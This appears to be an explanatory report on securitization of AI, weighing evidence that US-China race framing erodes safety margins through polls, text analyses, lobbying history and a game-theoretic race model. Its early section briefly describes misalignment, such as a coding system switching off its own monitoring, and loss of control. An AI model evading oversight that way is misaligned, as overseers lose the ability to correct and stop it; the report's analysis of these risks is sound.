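# Treating AI misuse as a national security threat, and what it does to the international AI race

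## What does it mean to treat AI misuse as a security threat?

How governments and companies describe the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) shapes what they do about them. Many treat AI chiefly as a weapon that a hostile state or group might use, and so rely on armed forces, intelligence agencies and trade controls. Others treat it as a product that may be faulty and that testers and regulators should handle. Some researchers suspect that treating AI as a weapon may push countries to race one another, and that the race may leave them less time to make sure AI systems stay under human control.

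A European regulator would probably see an AI model that finds flaws in computer programs as a product, and worry that it might miss a flaw and somebody would get hurt. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms sit close together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. In the European Union's texts, the label "high-risk" triggered requirements for technical documentation, quality management, and a conformity assessment, which is a check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. A defence planner would instead worry that the same model works very well for somebody else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes in its list of possible "superweapons" an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a state's critical infrastructure.

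These descriptions don't divide neatly by country. In the American texts that Guo and Zhang analysed, the terms most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which are engineering terms rather than military ones. In the Chinese texts, the closest term was "stability".

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen. It differs from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding system might switch off its own monitoring to finish a task sooner.

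Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a demanding definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and adds that even a permanent loss of control might leave humanity marginalized rather than extinct.

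The international report discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Separating them is useful because the remedies differ. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups dangers by their remedies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system about as capable as people at most cognitive work.) To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model could do serious harm and, if so, restricts access to it and guards it against theft. For misalignment, where the danger comes from the model rather than its user, the company starts with good oversight of the model.

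Measures against misalignment and misuse can also conflict. A model that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment methods plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, though some methods could in principle avoid it. A government that worries about only one danger could therefore make the other worse without noticing.

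### Securitization theory

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out this theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of the Copenhagen School.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, breaks the process into parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object (the thing in danger). The referent object is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the climate. An audience, perhaps the public or only a circle of officials, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the actor can take steps that the normal rules would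 not allow, up to suspending civil rights or going to war.

In an earlier essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that does something, such as making a promise or naming a ship. By calling a development a security problem, an official claims a special right to block it by whatever means are necessary. This claim outranks others because every other question becomes irrelevant if the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit. Survival therefore has to come before cost, fairness or anything else a parliament might want to weigh.

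An American case shows how the parts fit AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to speed up the development of AGI (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*). The commission is the actor, Congress the audience, China the threat, the United States the referent object, and the crash programme the exceptional measure. The recommendation alone is only a "securitizing move". Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that reserves the word securitization for a speech act that succeeds. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the same test to AI, requiring legislatures or publics to accept the threat and tolerate the extraordinary response. On its account, competition between the United States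 and China makes American audiences readier to do so.

A securitized issue can still be a real danger. Terrorist attacks are real, and governments have cited them to justify mass surveillance and war, even though traffic accidents kill many more people each year, as Critical Legal Thinking points out. A pathogen designed with an AI model's help would kill people however governments had described the threat. Securitization theory explains how such descriptions gain political force, but judging how dangerous AI is requires separate evidence.

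### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Security language comes in more than one form. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separated threats, which directly cause harm (an approaching army), from risks, which make harm possible (a weak flood wall). Writing about climate change, Corry held that the politics of risk was not securitization. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, counted it as "risk-oriented" securitization when they compared Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells then applied the 2023 paper's scheme to AI.

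In threat-based framing, a danger is the work of a hostile adversary who must be defeated. In risk-based framing, it is a set of conditions to manage through precaution and regulation. In ordinary politics, it is one more issue to bargain over. The AI examples in the table all come from the American government: the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress; President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI; and Secretary of State Antony Blinken's 2024 remarks on AI and sustainable development. The other rows adapt the scheme of Rhinard and colleagues.

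| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the problem | Something is about to do direct harm to an object they value | Certain conditions could lead to harm | People can measure the matter and adjust it |
| What they want done | Defend against an outside threat | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit, trading one good against another |
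| What the description justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise |
| AI example | The commission's 2019 report, with AI as an asset in the rivalry with China | Biden's 2023 order, with AI as a source of future dangers to manage | Blinken's 2024 remarks, with no enemy and no object in need of protection |

The row on justification matters most for the link between security talk and AI safety. A safety margin is the time, testing and restraint a developer keeps between what a system can do and what the developer allows it to do. Risk-based framing directly justifies such margins, while threat-based framing justifies freedom of action, so anyone who also wants a margin has to win a separate argument for it.

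Real documents don't fit neatly into the columns. Biden's order named national security among the things at stake, yet it required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that drug makers and the aviation industry routinely have similar duties.

Wæver saw early on that security language tends to enlarge the state, which many critics hold against it. Elites decide what counts as a security problem, so those in power can "always try to use the instrument of securitization" to take control of an issue. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) see the same danger in plans to protect all of humanity, because whoever defines humanity's interest also chooses the means. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument as one that leads to global surveillance.

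Defenders reply that some dangers are grave enough to be treated as security threats. Hendrycks and colleagues call a national security lens the most effective framework for AI's challenges. The debate over climate change also gives defenders some support. In a review of that debate, Oels (2012) reports that the Copenhagen School had warned of drastic measures adopted through undemocratic procedures, but empirical work found no evidence of such measures or procedures.

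That record is only partly reassuring for AI. Climate change has no enemy government behind it, and the security language that Rhinard and colleagues found in the three countries they studied focused on risk and was treated as business as usual. The AI debate has a named adversary, and an official body has already proposed a Manhattan Project. The climate case is therefore better evidence about the risk-based framing of AI than about the threat-based one. The warning is also hard to test. By Oels's account, the Copenhagen School counts climate change as a failed securitization because no exceptional measures followed, and if such cases are counted that way, hardly any outcome could disprove the theory.

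### Humanity, rival states and the security dilemma

The referent object, meaning what is to be protected, is usually a nation. When it is humanity as a whole, the process is called macrosecuritization, a term from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). A well-known AI example is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

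Buzan and Wæver argued that securitization works most easily among states and similar groups, because states readily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of everyone struggles to find an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that having a clearly defined "other" strengthens a nation's sense of identity, and humanity has no such "other". Rivalry between great powers has also caused earlier attempts to securitize threats to all of humanity to fail.

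In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe, so both arm even though neither wants a rivalry. The political scientist John Herz gave the idea its classic statement in 1950. Suppose one country builds a huge data centre to defend its networks against hackers. Its neighbour cannot see what the computers are doing and knows they could also plan attacks, so it builds a data centre of its own. The first country then takes this as proof that it was right to worry. AI seems especially prone to this dilemma because so much of the equipment can serve civilian, defensive and offensive purposes. The dilemma can arise without threat-based framing, but such framing probably makes it worse by leading each side to assume that the other's intentions are hostile.

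### Three fears that people merge

A warning about AI "in the wrong hands" can express any of three fears, and they call for different policies.

One fear is that terrorists or criminals will misuse AI, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Rival governments share it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, and they suggest tracking advanced chips and training models to refuse harmful requests. When one country makes its developers add safeguards against biological misuse, people abroad become safer too.

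A hostile state has its own chips and engineers, and perhaps its own models, so refusals built into an American model won't stop it from misusing AI. The defender can still do a lot to protect itself without building more capable AI, by hardening its networks or threatening to retaliate.

Another fear is that a hostile state will become stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the possession of advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power, because large numbers of AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce. A country that grew rich and powerful this way would not have misused AI, yet this may be the fear that most tempts leaders to drastic action. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China could become a stronger rival. Safeguards on a model don't address this fear.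 A government that holds it will want to develop AI faster or slow its rival down, unless the two can agree on limits.

Even careful writers combine some of these fears. Hendrycks and colleagues give terrorism its own heading but discuss both fears about states under "strategic competition". This matters because a frightening story about a home-made virus can add urgency to a policy that really aims to stay ahead of China and may do little about viruses. Sometimes one measure does serve several purposes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that if a government makes AI companies protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Chinese spies, the weights also become harder for terrorists to get.

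### The suspected chain

The worry about security language and AI safety amounts to a chain of causes with four links:

1. Threat-based framing persuades people that a rival's AI endangers them.
2. Once persuaded, they change policy: they restrict chip exports, push AI into the military, or drop rules that might slow their own developers.
3. The new policies make rivals speed up, which produces or intensifies an AI race, meaning competition in which developers or states hurry mainly because they fear that a rival will get there first.
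4. Speed shrinks safety margins, and so raises the risk of misalignment and, at worst, of loss of control.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, which creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Its evidence includes comments that AI companies submitted in 2025 on the American government's plan for AI. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favouring technological dynamism and open markets best served national security. This shows that companies use the language of national security, but it is weak evidence that the language changed anything, because Amazon would probably have asked for such policies anyway, given its interests.

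Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national securitization could lead states to put ever more resources into the race and to act with less caution. They present this as a possibility and did not measure it. Rivals might hurry for other reasons, such as profit or prestige, whatever the US government says. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

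A chain of this length can seem plausible even though it is hard to establish. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold only about 24% of the time. That figure is just an illustration, since the links are matters of degree, but it is a reason to look for evidence on each link separately. The second link could also lead to a different outcome, because an official who fears an AI-designed pathogen may well respond by demanding more testing of AI models before their release, which would widen the safety margin.

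## Who describes AI as a weapon in rivals' hands, and does it change minds?

Threat-based framing can set off a race only if some people use it and others believe it. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley use it. It is much harder to tell whether the framing has changed anyone's mind, and researchers have hardly tested this.

### What 25 American texts contain

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language of 25 texts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. For the press, they chose CNN and the *New York Times* for their wide reach. The technical texts ranged from joint statements by scientists to "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former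 OpenAI employee.

They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after reading the texts once. They then recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

Two government documents differed widely in their emphasis on "militarization" and "regulation". In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times. The share for "militarization" was higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.

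The overlaps between codes bear more directly on safety. Across all 25 texts, "adversary" appeared 255 times, overlapping with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Risk" appeared 1,135 times, overlapping with "militarization" 27 times and with "regulation" 66 times. Passages about an adversary therefore almost never discussed regulation. That fits the worry about threat-based framing, but it doesn't show that naming an adversary caused writers to leave regulation out, since a commission on national security already has a mandate to write about defence.

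The contrast between the commission and Biden's order could also reflect differences in author, purpose, year or president. A presidential order that tells agencies what to do will be full of regulation whatever its author fears. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the type of institution shapes the language. They also consider whether the party in power does, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call that idea inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI mostly avoided threat language.

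A small, hand-picked sample can show that both kinds of language exist, but not how common each is in American government or whether either is spreading. The article reports no check on whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. Its three groups of speakers leave out defence contractors and company lobbyists, who have been among the keenest promoters of a race with China. Word counts also can't show whether readers were persuaded.

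### Who promoted the story of a race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced the story's promoters in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Liu, a journalist, covered much of the same history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. All four consider the story overstated and harmful, so they had a reason to pick examples that support their view, but most of the examples are public statements that anyone can check.

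In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the AI contest to the space race. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

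Technology companies soon used the same story to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' personal data. He warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to win favor with the Chinese government.

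Defence suppliers used the threat of rivals' AI to argue for military spending. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that the country that adopted new technology for warfare fastest would win. Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion from the Department of Defense, and Scale AI got a $249 million deal in 2022.

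Another group came to the story from a fear of catastrophe. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk, meaning dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future, at Oxford. Matheny then worked for the national security commission and later in the White House, and *WIRED* named him among the people behind the 2022 limits on chip exports to China. After ChatGPT appeared, Liu writes, officials around Biden took up a set of ideas about AGI: that it was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped this view. (The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer.)

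Two essays from 2024 carried the argument to a wider audience. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that allied democracies scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy.

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the argument about rivals continued, but it was used to support different policies. The day after the inauguration, Wang published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". The administration's AI Action Plan sought "global dominance" by removing rules and spreading American technology abroad. By 2026 the argument had extended to AI safety, with Treasury secretary Scott Bessent writing that the real threat to safety was letting any country other than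 the United States set the global standard.

China's own rules could also serve as a warning against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds "AI nationalism" in the testimony, the belief that American companies advance the country's values by building AI. One witness urged senators not to adopt rules like China's, arguing that a state-driven approach would harm the public. Lobbyists elsewhere argued that American rules would let a less constrained China pull ahead. Both arguments favor lighter regulation in the United States, though they describe China in nearly opposite ways.

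### Belief or commercial interest?

The strongest evidence of commercial interest is what each company asked for. Nvidia designs the chips and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic buys chips, competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the Action Plan, as a reason for faster data centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. If these companies were reasoning from the threat alone, one would expect at least a few to ask for something that cost them money.

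The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that often criticises the industry, recalled in a House hearing record that in 2019 it had identified the loudest proponents of this view, who came mainly from technology companies and the American defence establishment. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race for global dominance is largely a fiction, and the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

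There is also good evidence of sincere belief. Biden's officials had no chips to sell, and they seem to have been blunter in private than in public. Reporters at Axios recalled that every background conversation with the president's senior team came back to China, though such briefings are still meant to influence coverage, so this is suggestive at best. Matheny was studying threats to humanity's survival before most of Washington had heard of AGI. Even Aschenbrenner's case is ambiguous. Soon after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a financial interest in his forecast, but people who bet heavily on a forecast usually believe it.

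Self-interest explains the policies better than it explains the fear. A company doesn't have to invent a rival if it can hire, fund or quote people who already worry about one. China's 2017 plan also stated an aim of world leadership. Motives may matter less than this debate suggests, because a minister in Beijing who hears an American executive call for victory in "the AI War" will probably respond the same way whether or not the executive means it.

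### Did the fear of misuse come first?

Most early examples of the case for racing start with the fear of falling behind, rather than with attacks that a rival or a terrorist might carry out using AI. This suggests that fear of misuse did not drive the case. Zuckerberg spoke of competitors, and the article in *The Atlantic* described a technological contest. Defence officials and contractors did talk about Chinese military power, but mainly as a reason for America to build the same weapons.

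People were already worried about misuse at that time. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. Respondents rated the importance of managing various problems from 0 to 3. AI cyberattacks scored 2.59, keeping AI aligned with human values 2.55, and preventing an American arms race with China 2.52 (GovAI, 2019). The public evidently considered misuse about as pressing as the arms race, but misuse rarely came up in the speeches about China.

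The 25 texts coded by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells show the same pattern. "Security" overlapped with "adversary" 25 times and with "terrorism" only 7 times. Altman later combined the two fears when he warned, in a remark that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, that the United States had to lead in AI because "our adversaries" would use it. His warning about misuse supported a request that OpenAI had been making in various forms since 2017.

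Companies and contractors, then, seem mostly to have added misuse to a case they had already made. Matheny and others who feared catastrophe seem to have started with the danger of the technology and turned to China later. Biden's policy is harder to place, since one of his stated reasons for keeping advanced AI away from China was that China might misuse it, either for cyberattacks or to strengthen its military.

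This is a rough test. Liu was collecting statements about a race, so her article was likely to include few warnings unrelated to one. People's first public statements may also not reflect what first worried them. But if the ordering is right, the companies' and contractors' case for racing never depended on misuse, so better safeguards against it would do little to calm them.

### How Chinese officials and scholars talk

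Chinese officials often describe AI as more like electricity than a weapon. In an article in the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning agency compared it with the steam engine and the internet. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed national AI strategy, focuses on using AI across industry, and according to Transformer it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The usual Chinese term for AGI also sounds much less momentous than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

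Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). That claim is about one story, and Chinese leaders do connect AI with security and rivalry. An analysis in Lawfare describes the Chinese state as treating AI as a strategic capability, central to both economic modernisation and geopolitical competition. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, about self-reliance in AI and gaining a competitive edge, according to Brian Wong in Transcend's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US*. Reuters reports that China has also told its leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

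In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng applied securitization theory to China, arguing that the central government used security language to mobilise local governments, companies and the public behind AI. In 2025, Zeng published work on ChatGPT as a threat to regime security, meaning the Party's hold on power. A foreign chatbot could presumably pose such a threat without any hostile user, just by answering political questions freely. A government worried about this would want to censor foreign models and build its own, but it would have much less reason to hurry towards AGI.

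Chinese warnings about AI tend to focus on protecting different things, such as political stability and independence from foreign technology. Some also concern the technology itself. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might escape human control.

American language may nonetheless be affecting the Chinese debate. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a "race" is changing how policymakers, industries and the public in both countries understand the relationship. The most concrete evidence is an anecdote from Samm Sacks, an American researcher of Chinese technology policy, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who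 were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark can't show how Beijing makes decisions, but it describes a plausible way for the race framing to do harm, by weakening advocates of caution in the other country.

### An experiment on the public

In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether messages persuade people by randomly assigning which respondents read them and comparing the groups' answers. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives their account. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more, while each of the other groups read an additional message.

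All respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of the race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The percentages below combine the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers and are weighted to match the adult population.

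| Group (number of people) | Additional message | Agree: invest | Disagree: invest | Agree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (510) | None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalism (505) | Military and industry leaders want more spending; a leaked memo says China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" may get there first | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks (493) | Both countries may deploy military AI they can't fully understand or control; Elon Musk warns of a third world war | 46% | 20% | 50% |
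| Common humanity (492) | The same warning about military AI; Stephen Hawking describes both the dangers and the promise of AI | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The nationalist message, the closest of the three to the race story, didn't raise support for military AI. Support was slightly lower than in the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The only clear effect came from the warning about war, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI. The change was small in absolute terms. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average answer fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, and the share who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

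Even this effect may be fragile. The common humanity group read the same paragraph about military AI that nobody could fully control, with Hawking's words in place of Musk's, but their answers on military investment hardly differed from the control group's. Perhaps the phrase "World War Three" caused the effect, or perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending offset the alarm. The study also compared three messages with the control group on two statements each. Even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of these six comparisons would pass the usual test of significance.

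The null result for the nationalist message also has limits. The control group had already read about an arms race and Chinese weapons, so the experiment measured the effect of strengthening that story rather than the effect of hearing it at all. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2 points on the scale. Respondents read a single short passage in 2018, before chatbots were in common use. A message that people hear for years from leaders they trust may affect them quite differently.

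No published experiment seems to have tested misuse framing itself. Zhang and Dafoe tested messages about a rival government getting ahead and about an accidental war. To test misuse framing properly, researchers would describe the same AI system to different groups as a tool for terrorists, a weapon for China, or a machine that might escape control, then ask each group about racing, chip exports and safety testing. If support for racing grew only in the group that read about China, that would be evidence that the rival matters more than the misuse. No one seems to have repeated the arms-race test now that most people have used AI themselves. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes almost entirely from polls, which record opinions but can't show what caused them.

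### What polls add

Americans would like their country to lead in AI, though many don't feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in a June survey of 3,488 adults that 43% thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Older people were much more likely to consider it extremely or very important, at 56% of those over 64 compared with 26% of those under 30.

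The same survey casts some doubt on the idea that people want to race because they think they are losing. While 36% of Americans said China was ahead in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% against 30%), yet only 34% of Democrats thought leading was extremely or very important, compared with 54% of Republicans. These party averages may hide a different pattern among individuals, but on this evidence party loyalty matters more than beliefs about who is winning.

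RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives a more hawkish picture, concluding that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. RAND also notes that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app on both major American app stores after its release in January 2025. Many people who want the US to stay ahead of China still seem willing to install Chinese apps.

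*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result, and more Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. But in a survey by the same company a year earlier, a majority had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Similarly, Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that people's support for military investment barely predicted whether they supported cooperation. A politician can therefore find a majority for either policy by asking voters about that policy alone.

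Other polls also found support for AI safety measures, though some of the sponsors are advocates on the issue. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor, reported on a poll paid for by a coalition of artists' organisations. In 2024, TIME reported that large majorities in both parties were sceptical of racing China without regulation at home. The wording of the questions surely raised support, since few people would oppose an off switch. Still, so many surveys would be unlikely to produce similar results if the public had accepted the race story.

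These trade-off questions can't measure how much the China argument changes minds, because everyone in the survey hears about China. An experiment would ask half the sample about stricter rules without mentioning a rival. The difference in support between the two halves would show how much support the argument takes away. That difference could be large even though a majority still favors safety.

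*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, which include both supposed rivals in the AI race. The study measured perceived risk from AI in general rather than fear of an enemy, so it doesn't show how people respond when the danger is tied to a particular country.

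### The audience in Washington

The audience that matters may be officials rather than the public. Wæver's theory allows the audience for a security claim to be a small circle of officials, and the people who decide on AI policy in Washington hear about China far more often than the average voter does. Samm Sacks told Transformer that the usefulness of invoking China is an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is right, the race story persuades the people who write budgets and rules even while most voters remain lukewarm, though nobody has tested this with an experiment on those officials.

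Officials may also use the story without having been persuaded by it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had shown Trump was right to revoke Biden's order on AI. But R1 can hardly have caused that decision, because Trump revoked the order on the day the model was released, 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

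## How can fear of a rival lead a developer to take less care?

Fear of a rival doesn't necessarily make a developer careless, because even one that badly wants to win has good reason not to build a system that ruins everybody, itself included. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps explain why a developer might take less care anyway. Its models can show which beliefs and circumstances would make it tempting to cut corners, but not whether any real developer has done so.

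### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. The version below has two teams, and each knows how capable both are.

- Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is its capability minus s, since precautions slow it down. The team with the higher score builds its AI first and wins.
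- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team thinks a rival's win would be than its own. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's win would be as bad as a disaster.

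Call the more capable team the leader, the other team the laggard, and the gap between their capabilities Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard then has two options:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the laggard, so the laggard can expect s(1 − e).
2. It can overtake. To make up for its lower capability, it has to set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's. It then wins, and can expect slightly less than s − Δ.

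The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at that level, winning isn't worth the extra risk to the second team. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derived it as a limiting case of a more general model. They found that the laggard's safety is (1 − e)Δ/e whenever the leader's is below 1. That is Δ less than the leader's, so the two scores are level, and the leader would lose if it took any more care. The laggard never wins this race, but the possibility that it might is enough to make the leader cut corners.

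### What happens when enmity rises

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

The teams' skills are the same in every row, and the same team wins each time. At e = 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If the laggard could promise not to overtake, the leader would take full precautions, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. Both get 60% less than that because neither can rely on such a promise.

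In the model, threat-based framing raises e because it presents a rival's victory as intolerable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a similar term, a "rivalry coefficient", which sets how much a country's security suffers when its opponent's AI improves. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because the states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology could give the winner so much power that losing would be dangerous. People who discuss AI as a security threat often make both claims.

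Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster seems. Suppose officials on both sides value their own victory at +10, the rival's at −10 and a disaster at −30. Losing the race is 20 points worse than winning and a disaster is 40 points worse, so e is 20/40, or 0.5. If they come to see a disaster as worse, at −70, e falls to 20/80, or 0.25, though they dislike each other as much as before. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would double. A warning about loss of control therefore lowers e and a warning about China raises it, even when the same person gives both.

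The effect also depends on which side is afraid. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the laggard's. So if the United States is ahead, American alarm about China lowers American safety indirectly, if it alarms China too. Chinese developers then become readier to cut corners to avoid an American victory, and American developers cut corners to stay in front. If the United States is behind, or if neither side knows how capable the other is, American fear can lower safety without first alarming China.

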